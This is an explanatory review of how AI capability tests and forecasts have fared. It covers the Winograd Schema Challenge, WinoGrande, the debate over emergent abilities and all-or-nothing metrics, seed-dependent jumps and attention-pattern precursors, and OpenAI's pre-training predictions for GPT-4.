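*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presented the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. In the Turing test, a program can dodge questions with jokes and small talk, and judges may disagree about the result. A schema has two possible answers, only one of which is right, so any computer can mark it.

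The swapped word was the main defence against tricks. A program might always choose the noun nearest to the pronoun. That rule gives the same answer for both sentences of a pair, so it is right for only one of them. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the rule would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve from word associations. They rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. In another pair, a racing car zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. "Racing car" and "fast" often occur together in text, so the designers changed the car to a delivery van. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that searching a huge collection of text wouldn't reliably give the answer.

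In "The Winograd Schema Challenge", Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern claimed that anything that answered the schema questions correctly would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person. They expected the winner to be a program with explicit knowledge of things such as space, time and emotions, and rules for reasoning about them. But they allowed other approaches, and would accept statistical methods if those worked better.

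Some of their colleagues saw early that computers might solve Winograd schemas without understanding them. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, print an email that Hofstadter sent to Davis in February 2011. He predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He had predicted the opposite about chess 32 years earlier. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably get a computer to solve the schemas. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers.

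### From 58% to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place on 11 July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, that the first round used 60 pronoun problems taken from literature, which were easier to collect than true schemas. The best entry got 58% right, too low to win a prize or reach the second round, which would have used true schemas. Most of the other entries contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new problems.

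Yudkowsky's conference panel took place not long afterwards. The expert who cited Winograd schemas mentioned a recent result between 50% and 60%, and was quite confident that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever techniques they used.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that there had been a breakthrough on Winograd schemas within months, and cited a paper with a score of up to 70%. The breakthrough was probably smaller than it looked. Kocijan and colleagues list a 70% score from 2017, possibly the same one, but note that it was for a modified version of the standard 273-question set. Such versions usually contain only some of the questions. Another 2017 system scored 52.8% on the standard set.

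Language models brought real progress. One way to use them is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. A system from 2018 scored 63.7% on the standard set of 273 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 70.7% early in 2019. Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019. In June another team scored 89% on a related set of schemas, and in November a system scored 90.1% on the standard set. People usually score between 92% and 96% on questions of this kind.

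According to Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay, the expert's forecast had about a year left, so it ran until around the end of 2018. The forecast held, but scores passed 90% only about half a year later. Anyone who took it to mean that 90% was a long way off would have been wrong. Scores took nearly three years to rise from 58% to 72.5%, then six months to reach 90.1%. The 58% figure comes from a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough.

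The last jump came when Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, took a stronger language model and trained it further on tens of thousands of new puzzles in the same style. Kocijan and colleagues object that there is no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, since the schemas were supposed to test understanding the program already had. But special training soon turned out not to be essential, when OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 88.3% without it in 2020.

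### What the scores had measured

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had designed or promoted the Winograd schema test, concluded in 2022 that passing it doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence.

Word associations gave away the answer to 37 of the 273 questions (13.6%). In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. These questions can't explain most of a 90% score, because a system that used associations to get all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

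The set of Winograd schemas also covered only a small part of common sense. Good schemas are hard to write because both sentences have to sound natural with only a word or two changed. Davis could write about three an hour. Only one schema in the set concerned what one person knows about another person's beliefs, and hardly any drew on practical skills such as knitting or farming.

There was also direct evidence that systems got answers right for the wrong reasons. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and colleagues in which scores fell significantly under stricter marking and with less help from the training data. That study covered only systems with special training on the task, so it doesn't apply to GPT-3. Other researchers wrote correct and incorrect explanations for each answer, and found that systems that chose the right answer often couldn't tell which explanations were correct.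 These results are from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

Programs with explicit rules, which Levesque and colleagues had favoured, did badly for a different reason: software was poor at converting the sentences into logic. One reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people did the conversion and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software did the conversion. Language models worked without this conversion, which few people had thought possible.

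The designers blame themselves for assuming that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Hofstadter had assumed the same about chess. People can easily mistake this assumption for evidence that a task is AI-complete, because the human way of doing the task is the only one they have seen until a machine does it.

### A harder version

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether language models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. They paid people online to write pairs of sentences and collected about 44,000 usable problems. They then removed problems that simple statistical methods could easily solve.

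To filter the problems, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random portions of the data and had each predict the answers to the rest. If more than three quarters of the predictions for a problem were correct, it became a candidate for removal. They removed up to 500 problems at a time and repeated the process until 12,282 were left. In one pair they removed, a monkey played with balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve this pair without any knowledge of monkeys, by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked.

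People scored 94% on the new set, and the best system scored 79.1%. A system of the same type had scored 90.1% on the original schemas, so that result probably overstated its common sense. By 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached about 91% on the new set, but Kocijan and colleagues thought this reflected little progress in common sense. They also found that many of the filtered problems were badly written or could still be solved by word association, and that more than half had lost their twin sentence, which was the main defence against tricks.

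WinoGrande can also rank a less general system above a more general one. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. That is lower than UNICORN's score from two years earlier, although GPT-4 could do far more kinds of work. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because UNICORN had special training on these puzzles and the scores may not come from the same questions.

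### Moving the goalposts

People impressed by AI often complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds, and there is some truth in this. For instance, Kocijan and colleagues say researchers never believed chess was essential to an intelligent agent, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had suggested something close to that, as had Hofstadter.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on forecasts of AGI, defends the critics by arguing that people can't see why a task falls short of general intelligence until a machine has done it. According to the essay, almost anyone would once have said that a top mark in an advanced school biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 then did very well in the exam, apparently using shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts.

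In the worked example, a pass should raise the probability of a narrow method from 20% to 54%, so it is correct to think less of the test. But the pass should also raise the probability of AGI, so leaving it at 10% is a mistake. Critics can justify a figure close to 10% if they can identify the narrow method, as they could with Deep Blue. If they only assume that one was used, their reasoning is circular.

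They also have to treat passes and failures consistently. In the example, if no system passes, the probability of AGI falls from 10% to about 1%. So anyone who cited the poor scores of 2016 as a sign that AGI was far away should have counted the good scores of 2019 as some evidence that it was nearer.

Davis reviewed Hofstadter's book after an earlier match, in 1996, which Kasparov won. The review lists simple questions about chess that Deep Blue couldn't answer, which is a good reason not to conclude much from its play. But Davis also took Kasparov's win as proof that Hofstadter was right about the power of abstract thought, and added that the essential point would remain even if a later machine won. He shouldn't have counted the win as evidence for a claim that he thought a loss couldn't weaken.

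Critics are more convincing when they say beforehand what would and wouldn't impress them. Hofstadter did this in an email eight years before the schemas were solved. *The AI Progress Paradox* does it too. It points out that the tasks language models had mastered needed no background on a particular job and could take a qualified person a few minutes. It compares these successes to one tennis player winning several tournaments, which tells us nothing about how she would do in a cycling race. This argument commits its author to being impressed if AI can do long pieces of work that depend on a lot of context.

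Chess and the Winograd schemas are also fair reasons to trust tests less in general. Someone who now puts the chance that a narrow method can pass a test at 50% instead of 20% should raise the probability of AGI only to about 24% after a pass on a single test. But GPT-3 did well on the schemas without special training for them, and it could also translate and answer questions on many subjects. When one system passes many different tests without special training, it is much less likely to be using a separate trick for each.

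## Abilities that appeared suddenly as language models grew

GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that. On a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, smaller versions scored near zero, then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. Jumps like these are the main reason to think that a score near zero is weak evidence that an ability is far away.

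### Near zero until a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They observed that the smaller models failed, but whether anyone could have predicted the larger models' success depends on what a forecaster extrapolates, since something other than the score may have been improving all along.

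In most of these tests, researchers gave a trained model a few worked examples and then a new question, with no more training. GPT-3's arithmetic score hardly changed while the computing power used in training grew by several factors of ten. GPT-3 needed its full 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

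One case resembles Fermi's mistake about the chain reaction. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's scores stayed near chance even at its largest size. Its developers, who knew the model best, suspected a flaw in its design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. In 2022 Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, which showed that a larger model was enough.

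The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance but a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better, possibly because of better training data. At first, training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour at 11 billion. A forecaster relying on the threshold from one family of models could have been badly wrong about the next.

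Even the largest models of 2022 failed dozens of other tasks. Wei and colleagues call these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but say some abilities may never emerge. The flat performance curves did not show which tasks future models would be able to do.

### An all-or-nothing score

In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving steadily and that the scoring rules made the improvement look sudden.

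Suppose an answer needs *n* correct steps, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of a fully correct answer = *p*ⁿ

The chance of getting all ten steps right is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, about 35% when *p* is 0.9, and about 90% when *p* is 0.99. The table also shows the average number of mistakes and the results for a task of 100 steps.

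| Chance of getting one step right | All 10 steps right | Average mistakes in 10 steps | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

On a ten-step problem, a model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90% makes four fewer mistakes on average. If only perfect answers get credit, its score rises from almost zero to about a third.

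Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same answers by roughly how many symbols needed correcting, and the scores improved smoothly with size.

A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, so it looks completely unable to do the task. The researchers also gave the models a longer test, and every model did better than chance, even with the all-or-nothing rule. The formula is only an approximation because it treats the steps as independent, while a mistake in one digit of a sum can cause a mistake in the next. The researchers acknowledge this, but the measured curves had the shape they expected.

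Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model usually gets a mark if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score, which in this case is the square of the shortfall from 100%, is a smoother measure and falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

These two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, and people had claimed emergence under only four of them. The researchers could check only models whose answers they could obtain, so this doesn't prove that 92% of the jumps would disappear under another metric. For LaMDA, they rescored multiple-choice tasks that had shown jumps, and the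 jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a strict enough metric.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think his work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

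One reply is that people usually need the whole answer to be right. A payroll total with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. If a model's success rate on a ten-step job goes from 35% to 90%, its users can start relying on it for work they previously had to do themselves, even though its chance of getting each step right rose by only nine percentage points. The jump therefore matters even if other metrics would have let people predict it.

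The same arithmetic means that tests made of short questions can miss large gains on long tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step would hardly show on a one-step benchmark, which people would already consider saturated, but it would raise the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, so they may not need such high accuracy at each step.

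### Could anyone have named the smooth quantity beforehand?

Suppose three models of increasing size get each step of a ten-step task right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. They get all ten steps right only 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8% of the time, so they look unable to do the task if only complete answers are scored. Scoring each step reveals the steady improvement, and lets a forecaster predict that about 35% of complete answers will be right if accuracy per step keeps rising to 90%.

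To make that prediction, the forecaster has to know the steps, be able to score each one, and have reason to think the trend will continue. This is easy for addition, because every digit has a known correct value. It is much harder for a research project, because nobody has an agreed list of steps and two good researchers may take different ones.

Even if the probability a model gives to the correct answer rises smoothly, that may not be enough to predict its score on multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% gets the question right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection about metrics in 2022. For six emergent tasks in BIG-Bench, they measured how much probability models gave to the correct answers, and found improvement even in small models that scored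 near chance. But they reported that this improvement didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues made predictions and tested them, which counts in their favour. But they predicted how existing models' curves would change under another metric or with more questions, not how a model that nobody had trained yet would score. A smooth quantity found after a jump can explain the jump but comes too late to predict it. Scaling laws do specify one smooth quantity in advance, the average error over all text, but that is not the error on a particular task.

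### Jumps that remain under a smooth measure

Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval to test models at intermediate points in their training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once training loss fell below a certain level. If the choice of metric caused the jumps, the probability and the Brier score should have improved smoothly throughout.

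*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in the models' internal representations. According to the review, researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

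Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over metrics misses the point. He holds that an ability belongs to the network as a whole and can't be derived from what the individual artificial neurons do. He may be right, but that doesn't settle whether abilities are predictable. People knew at what temperature water boils long before they could explain boiling in terms of molecules. They learned this by boiling water many times, whereas a developer usually trains a large model once.

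### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called a seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with different seeds can produce different models from the same data and design. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

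*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines how much luck affects whether a model gains an ability. The researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between. The share that did well rose gradually with model size.

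An example with invented numbers shows how this can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model's chance of having the ability is 10%, 35%, 60% and 85% at four successive sizes. If a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. About one in three models of the second size would have the ability, but the developer could conclude that it requires the third size.

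There was also a real threshold. No one-layer model learned to do the longer sums, however wide the researchers made it, while some three-layer models did them well. But the threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. One failed run is therefore poor evidence that a model of that size can't learn a task, and another developer using the same recipe might succeed.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. This is evidence that a better metric doesn't always reveal smooth progress, and that an ability doesn't simply switch on at a fixed size.

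The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs fell into two groups. In some, the model scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while in the rest it scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the larger model scored around 25% or above.

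Much of this jump came from giving answers in the right form, and little of it from knowing chemistry or law. The split did not appear in the training loss, where the runs formed a single smooth cluster.

In a third experiment, the training data allowed two different rules for turning a statement into a question. One followed the sentence's grammatical structure, as English does, and the other was a shortcut based on word order. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% on test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some scored 0%. Developers can therefore know exactly what data they trained a model on without knowing which rule it learned.

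### What changes when the ability appears

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models for the cause of such jumps. It uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed.

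In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and had to supply that item. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

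The explanation involves attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. For the repetition task, one useful head attends to the preceding item and another locates the item to copy. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text.

The researchers took the first saved copy of the model that could do the task and the copy just before it. They inserted the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier one, in up to 16 heads, and changed nothing else. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the earlier copy lacked the right attention patterns but already had most of the other components it needed.

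The researchers needed the later model to find the missing patterns, so this method can't forecast the jump. The two copies were also at most 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000.

A separate experiment suggests why progress can be invisible for so long. Models had to predict rows of cells in which each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row above. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right cells, the models began to learn almost immediately. Nobody could have told from the scores alone whether a model only needed to find the right cells or would never learn the task.

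### Forecasting an ability from its precursor

A sign inside the model might give earlier warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, preprint, July 2026) tests this idea on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If the name "Marta Okafor" has appeared once, a model with this ability can predict "Okafor" when "Marta" appears again. Earlier research had found that an attention head that attends to the previous word develops before induction does.

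Howe trained 30 two-layer models with the same design and different random seeds on an artificial language. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to acquire induction. Models in which it formed earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it detected the jump roughly as it happened.

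Howe next tested the rule on new models, predicting before training them that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor. The prediction was right for all 10 models with a different width and less repetition in their data, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

The fixed-delay rule failed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the weights, more than doubled the gap between the precursor and induction. But the precursor still appeared about 84% of the way to induction. A new rule therefore multiplied the precursor's step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the range in which induction should appear. For example, a precursor at step 5,000 gave a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right for all five models in a further test.

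Howe also measured false alarms by training models that could not acquire induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training data had no repetition to learn from. In the first artificial language, the precursor gave no false alarms in ten runs on data without repetition. In a language designed so that looking at the previous word was useful for another reason, it gave false alarms in all ten runs. An alarm that always sounds, whether or not the event is coming, gives no evidence about the event. Requiring an early behavioural sign of induction as well as the precursor removed the false alarms.

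Forecasters of AGI lack this figure, which Howe obtained by deliberately producing failures. The preprint's only author kept the record of the advance predictions, but the preprint also reports several that failed. All the experiments ran on one graphics card.

### From small models to large ones

Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model they studied. Zhao and colleagues used tiny models and partly reset ones. Their results show that jumps can be real and partly random, but they don't show how much luck affects the newest abilities of the largest models.

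Howe found that the precursor to induction also appeared before induction in three families of publicly available language models with up to about a billion parameters. Howe couldn't use these models to test the forecasts for individual seeds, because each design had only one run.

The method would be much harder to apply to a frontier model. Researchers know what precedes induction, but not what precedes most of the abilities that people worry about. Howe also notes that a leading laboratory has one training run of its largest model and no comparable runs in which the ability was blocked. A precursor of AGI would be even harder to identify, since nobody knows which mechanisms AGI needs.

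Many small jumps can also add up to a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues support the idea that models learn many separate skills abruptly, at different times, while their average error falls steadily. A score that averages many skills should then also rise smoothly, but a model can do a job that requires all of them only once it has learned the last one.

How suddenly AGI seems to arrive could depend on how it is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues use a score that averages ten abilities, so it could approach 100% gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute has an all-or-nothing rule that requires success in every primarily non-physical occupation. A system could improve steadily in all of these occupations and still meet that requirement suddenly. Someone who tracked each occupation separately might be able to predict this, provided that the tests for each one were good.

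In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

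## What OpenAI could and could not predict about GPT-4 before training it

Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat until the results are good, so OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's average error and its success at many programming problems. But it found that GPT-4 did well on a task at which earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

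### Weights without labels

Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, each a number such as 0.031, and none has a label like "French" or "long division". An ability depends on many weights acting together on a particular input, and one weight can contribute to many abilities.

Developers can find out what a network will do with any one input by running it. But whether it can do tax law depends on what it does with an enormous number of possible inputs, and nobody has a general way to work that out from the weights. So developers try some questions and generalise from the answers.

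Before a model is trained, a forecaster knows only its planned size, data and computing power, and has to predict the result from patterns in earlier models.

### Predicting the average error

The best-known regularity is in training loss. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

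OpenAI fitted this scaling law to its small models:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the final loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. The fitted number *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "She opened the door and saw a".

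Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a loss of 2, *c* is 1 and *b* is −0.05. Ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above *c*, and ten thousand times removes about 37%, which brings the total loss down to 1.63.

OpenAI used small models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

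Scaling laws are easy to get wrong, though. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. The first, from 2020, held that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, which led developers to train early language models on too little text. The second, from 2022, found that model size and the amount of data should grow at the same rate.

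Lourie and colleagues attribute most of the trouble with small models to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was clear but predicted poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

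### Predicting success at programming

Users care about what a model can do, not about its loss. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its computing power. It found that this relation held approximately:

average of −log(pass rate) = α*C*⁻ᵏ

For example, a typical pass rate of 13.5% makes the left-hand side 2. If every tenfold increase in computing power cuts that by 37%, a thousandfold increase brings it down to 0.5, which means a typical pass rate of about 61%. (These numbers are invented too, and "typical" here means the geometric mean.)

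OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

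This method only works on problems that small models sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, researchers need about a million attempts to see one success, and if it never solves the problem, they have no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can predict improvement at something models can already do a little, but it doesn't help with abilities that the smaller models lack entirely, some of which AGI may require.

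Outsiders also can't easily check the result, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or computing power, and its report plots only one of the six groups. The company said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

An outsider's forecast of GPT-4 was less accurate. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews this forecast, in which the outsider estimated GPT-4's loss and predicted from it that the model could score 79.4% on MMLU, where the record was 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, beating the record by about 11 points instead of 4. The forecaster thinks the method's biggest limitation was that it ignored advances in algorithms.

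### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict is a task called Hindsight Neglect. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the contest's 99 entries won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

In Hindsight Neglect, the model sees ten examples of people who took a bet, each with the correct answer to whether the person made the right decision, and then judges a new case. In one case, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won $5. He made the wrong decision, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. But in all ten examples the people with good bets won and the people with bad bets lost, so judging a bet by its outcome fits the examples as well as judging it by its average payoff.

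Small models did about as well as guessing. Once training used around 10²² arithmetic operations, models began to do worse than guessing, and several model families kept getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 did well, although anyone extending that trend would have expected it to do very badly.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest why such a trend might reverse. The smallest models can neither judge the bet nor pick up the misleading pattern, so they guess. Medium-sized models score worst because they pick up the pattern and apply it consistently, which gives the wrong answer. Larger models may be able to judge the bet.

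A well-informed forecaster had some warning, because Google's PaLM had already shown the same recovery in 2022. This explanation gives a reason to expect a recovery at some model size, but no way to predict which size. It is also unclear whether the GPT-4 model in this test had received further training on human feedback, so size may not be the only cause. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on another of the prize-winning tasks, which tested whether models could ignore instructions planted in their input.

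### Small skills in a large average

An accurate forecast of loss is little help in predicting any one ability, because loss is an average over all text and most text doesn't require that ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on multiplication, and learning to multiply reduces the loss on those tokens by 2. Average loss then falls by only 0.0002. A forecast accurate to within 0.01 would look equally good whether or not the model could multiply.

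*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy et al., 2026) tested how well loss predicts the ranking of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging loss across tokens hides useful information. It presents a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. The network's average error over 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve based on loss.

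Loss may be a better guide when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that models with the same data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But Patel and colleagues cite other work in which models with nearly identical loss had quite different abilities. Zhao and colleagues' partly reset models also fell into two groups that couldn't be told apart by their loss. Even if the first finding is right, a forecaster still has to know which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached yet.

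### Predicting test scores

Later researchers have tried to find where predictability is lost between loss and test scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could say next. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power.

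The next scoring step counts only the probability the model gives to the listed options. This reduced the share of questions with such a close relationship to 40%, because the score now also depended on how much probability the model gave to each wrong option. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper on emergence, didn't restore it.

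*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, jumped, went up and down, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered, as one set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. The researchers say these problems exist under current practice and that better techniques may overcome them.

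Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from computing power, with a formula much like OpenAI's for HumanEval. For its Llama 3 models, Meta had used two stages, first predicting the probability of the correct answer and then converting it into a score. The Apple researchers found the direct method more accurate, because errors in the two stages compound.

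Over twelve benchmarks, their predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that some scores are predictable. However, the models whose scores they predicted used at most 6.7 times as much computing power as the models they used to fit the formula, while OpenAI had extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. They also excluded results less than five points above chance when fitting the formula, so like OpenAI they needed models that could already do the task a little.

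### What happens after pre-training

A forecast based on pre-training can also miss the effects of what developers do to the model afterwards. This mattered less for GPT-4's exam results, since OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after training on human feedback. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026, improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after pre-training. One technique lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which has led to especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

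Performance also depends on the prompt. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that giving a model worked examples, or prompting it to reason step by step, can change how its performance varies with size. Neither changes the model's weights or its pre-training loss.

One way to deal with this is to predict the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pre-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that 98% of models should not exceed at each amount of computing power. They then checked whether this limit held for models released in the following period, usually about three months.

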